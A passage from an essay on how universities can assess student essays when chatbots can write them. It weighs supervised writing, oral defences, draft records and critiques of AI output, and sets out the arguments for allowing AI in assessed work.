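Ansari illustrates the alternatives by redesigning one assignment, a 500-word description of the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory. A chatbot can write the essay that the original assignment asks for. Asking students to apply the theory to an unfamiliar case makes the task harder for a chatbot, but it can still draft an answer. Ansari calls such changes friction, because they slow AI use without showing who did the thinking, and they lose their effect as models improve. Leitzinger's request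 for personal experiences was also friction, and Sally still appeared in the essays.

Four other remedies aim to show who did the reasoning:

| Remedy | What it restores | Time | Fairness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | Attribution of what students can argue alone | Rooms and supervisors | Hard on students who need more time or assistive software | Little chance to research or revise |
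| Oral defence | Attribution of how well students understand their argument | A separate conversation with each student | Can disadvantage non-native speakers and some disabled students | Resembles defending a proposal at work |
| Records of drafts | Some attribution of how the argument developed | More to read for every essay | Burdens students who work irregularly, and exposes private notes | Resembles ordinary research |
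| Judging AI output | Attribution of critical judgement, if someone also checks it | New AI texts and questions to prepare | Students need equal access to AI | Resembles a growing share of office work |

Supervised writing gives the most direct evidence of what a student can do alone. Ansari describes a compulsory course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. Between 2% and 6% of students had failed in each of the previous four years, and 18.4% failed in the first year of the new exam. The content and the examiner stayed the same, but the researchers caution that other things changed. Students may have failed because they had less time or were more anxious, rather than because AI had been doing their work. Supervision doesn't rule out cheating either, and Dawson and colleagues cite evidence that students get illicit help from other people more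 often in exams than in assignments.

A supervised essay also tests a narrower skill. Ines couldn't ask a chatbot about coaching, but she also couldn't look up whether coaching raises scores. If she knew the question in advance, she could still memorise a chatbot's answer. Some teachers accept these limits. Asia News Network's *Indian colleges alarmed by AI misuse* (2025) reports that professors in India have turned to live handwritten exams and oral quizzes.

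An oral defence still lets students research and revise their essays. Afterwards, the teacher asks the student why she chose her evidence or what would change her mind. A student who has pasted in a chatbot's argument without understanding it will probably struggle. But if Ines has studied the point about coaching, she may defend it well. That would show that she understands the point, but not that she would have thought of it herself. Whether that is enough depends on what the course is meant to teach.

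Questioning each student for ten minutes takes 5 hours for a class of 30 and 50 hours for a course of 300. Ansari adds that unplanned questions after a presentation produce inconsistent evidence, so teachers have to prepare comparable questions for everyone. A student for whom oral questioning would be unfair could explain her reasoning in a supervised written task instead.

Checking records of drafts seems to take less work than holding an oral defence, but students can create the records after finishing the essay, and a chatbot can write a plausible plan and three rough versions. Even a genuine record may not show where an idea came from. Drafts are more useful as material for questions in an oral defence. For example, a teacher who sees that a student deleted a paragraph can ask why.

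Students can also show their reasoning by judging an AI's argument. A teacher might give them a chatbot's essay on testing and ask them to find its errors, check its claims against sources and justify their corrections. In the Swedish counterargument assignment, Adewumi and colleagues had students submit their own replies along with reviews of two classmates' replies. But a chatbot can criticise an essay too, so work done at home still needs a supervised or oral check.

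These remedies mostly help establish whose argument it is. Examiners can still reward handwriting or length in a supervised exam, or mistake confidence for understanding in an oral defence. Giving separate marks for claims, evidence and replies to objections, as the Ashoka researchers recommend, would do more to improve the marking itself.

### The case for keeping AI in assessed work

Many teachers would rather change what an essay mark means than exclude AI. If students and employers understand the mark as evidence of what someone can produce with the usual tools, AI help does not make it misleading. Graduates will use these tools at work, so universities may reasonably want to assess how well students direct them and catch their mistakes.

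*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) warns that treating all AI use as suspicious may punish disabled students and multilingual writers who rely on legitimate support. The paper also argues that take-home essays can still show research judgement if students have to frame their own question, justify their sources, explain their revisions and defend their claims. But the polished text alone may no longer be enough to show that judgement.

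Universities seem to be moving in this direction. Of the 55 policies and guidance documents that Ansari collected, only 4 prohibit AI by default, though the sample leans heavily towards Britain and includes publishers' policies, so it is a rough guide. The University of Sydney uses a common approach called the "two-lane" model, in which supervised assessments test what students can do alone and students may use AI in the rest. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for programming courses, where some tasks restrict AI, some permit it and some require it.

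In Ansari's summary, Curtis criticises the two-lane model and wants a third lane in which students may use AI for some purposes but not others. A teacher could then allow help with wording and still ask for the student's own reasons. Curtis rejects the view that an assessment has little value if nobody can fully enforce its rules. Enforcement in his lane would depend partly on AI detectors, alongside other evidence. Ansari doubts that limits on unsupervised work mean much without a further check.

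AI use may also harm learning. Ansari cites a trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had used traditional methods. The trial did not involve essays, but it suggests that a course could produce good AI-assisted work and still leave students knowing less. Unrestricted use can also favour students who pay for better tools. Uppsala University therefore requires free access to approved tools wherever a course expects students to use AI.

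In slides for a 2025 talk, published by AMICAL (2025), Dawson suggests matching AI help to what each student is learning. A teacher can let AI support skills that students are still developing, or take over those they have already mastered. Ines could study a chatbot's objections while she learns to find her own, and Farah, who can already spell, could leave her spelling to the chatbot. But a teacher can be sure that Farah has mastered a skill only if she has shown it without AI, so this approach also needs some supervised work.
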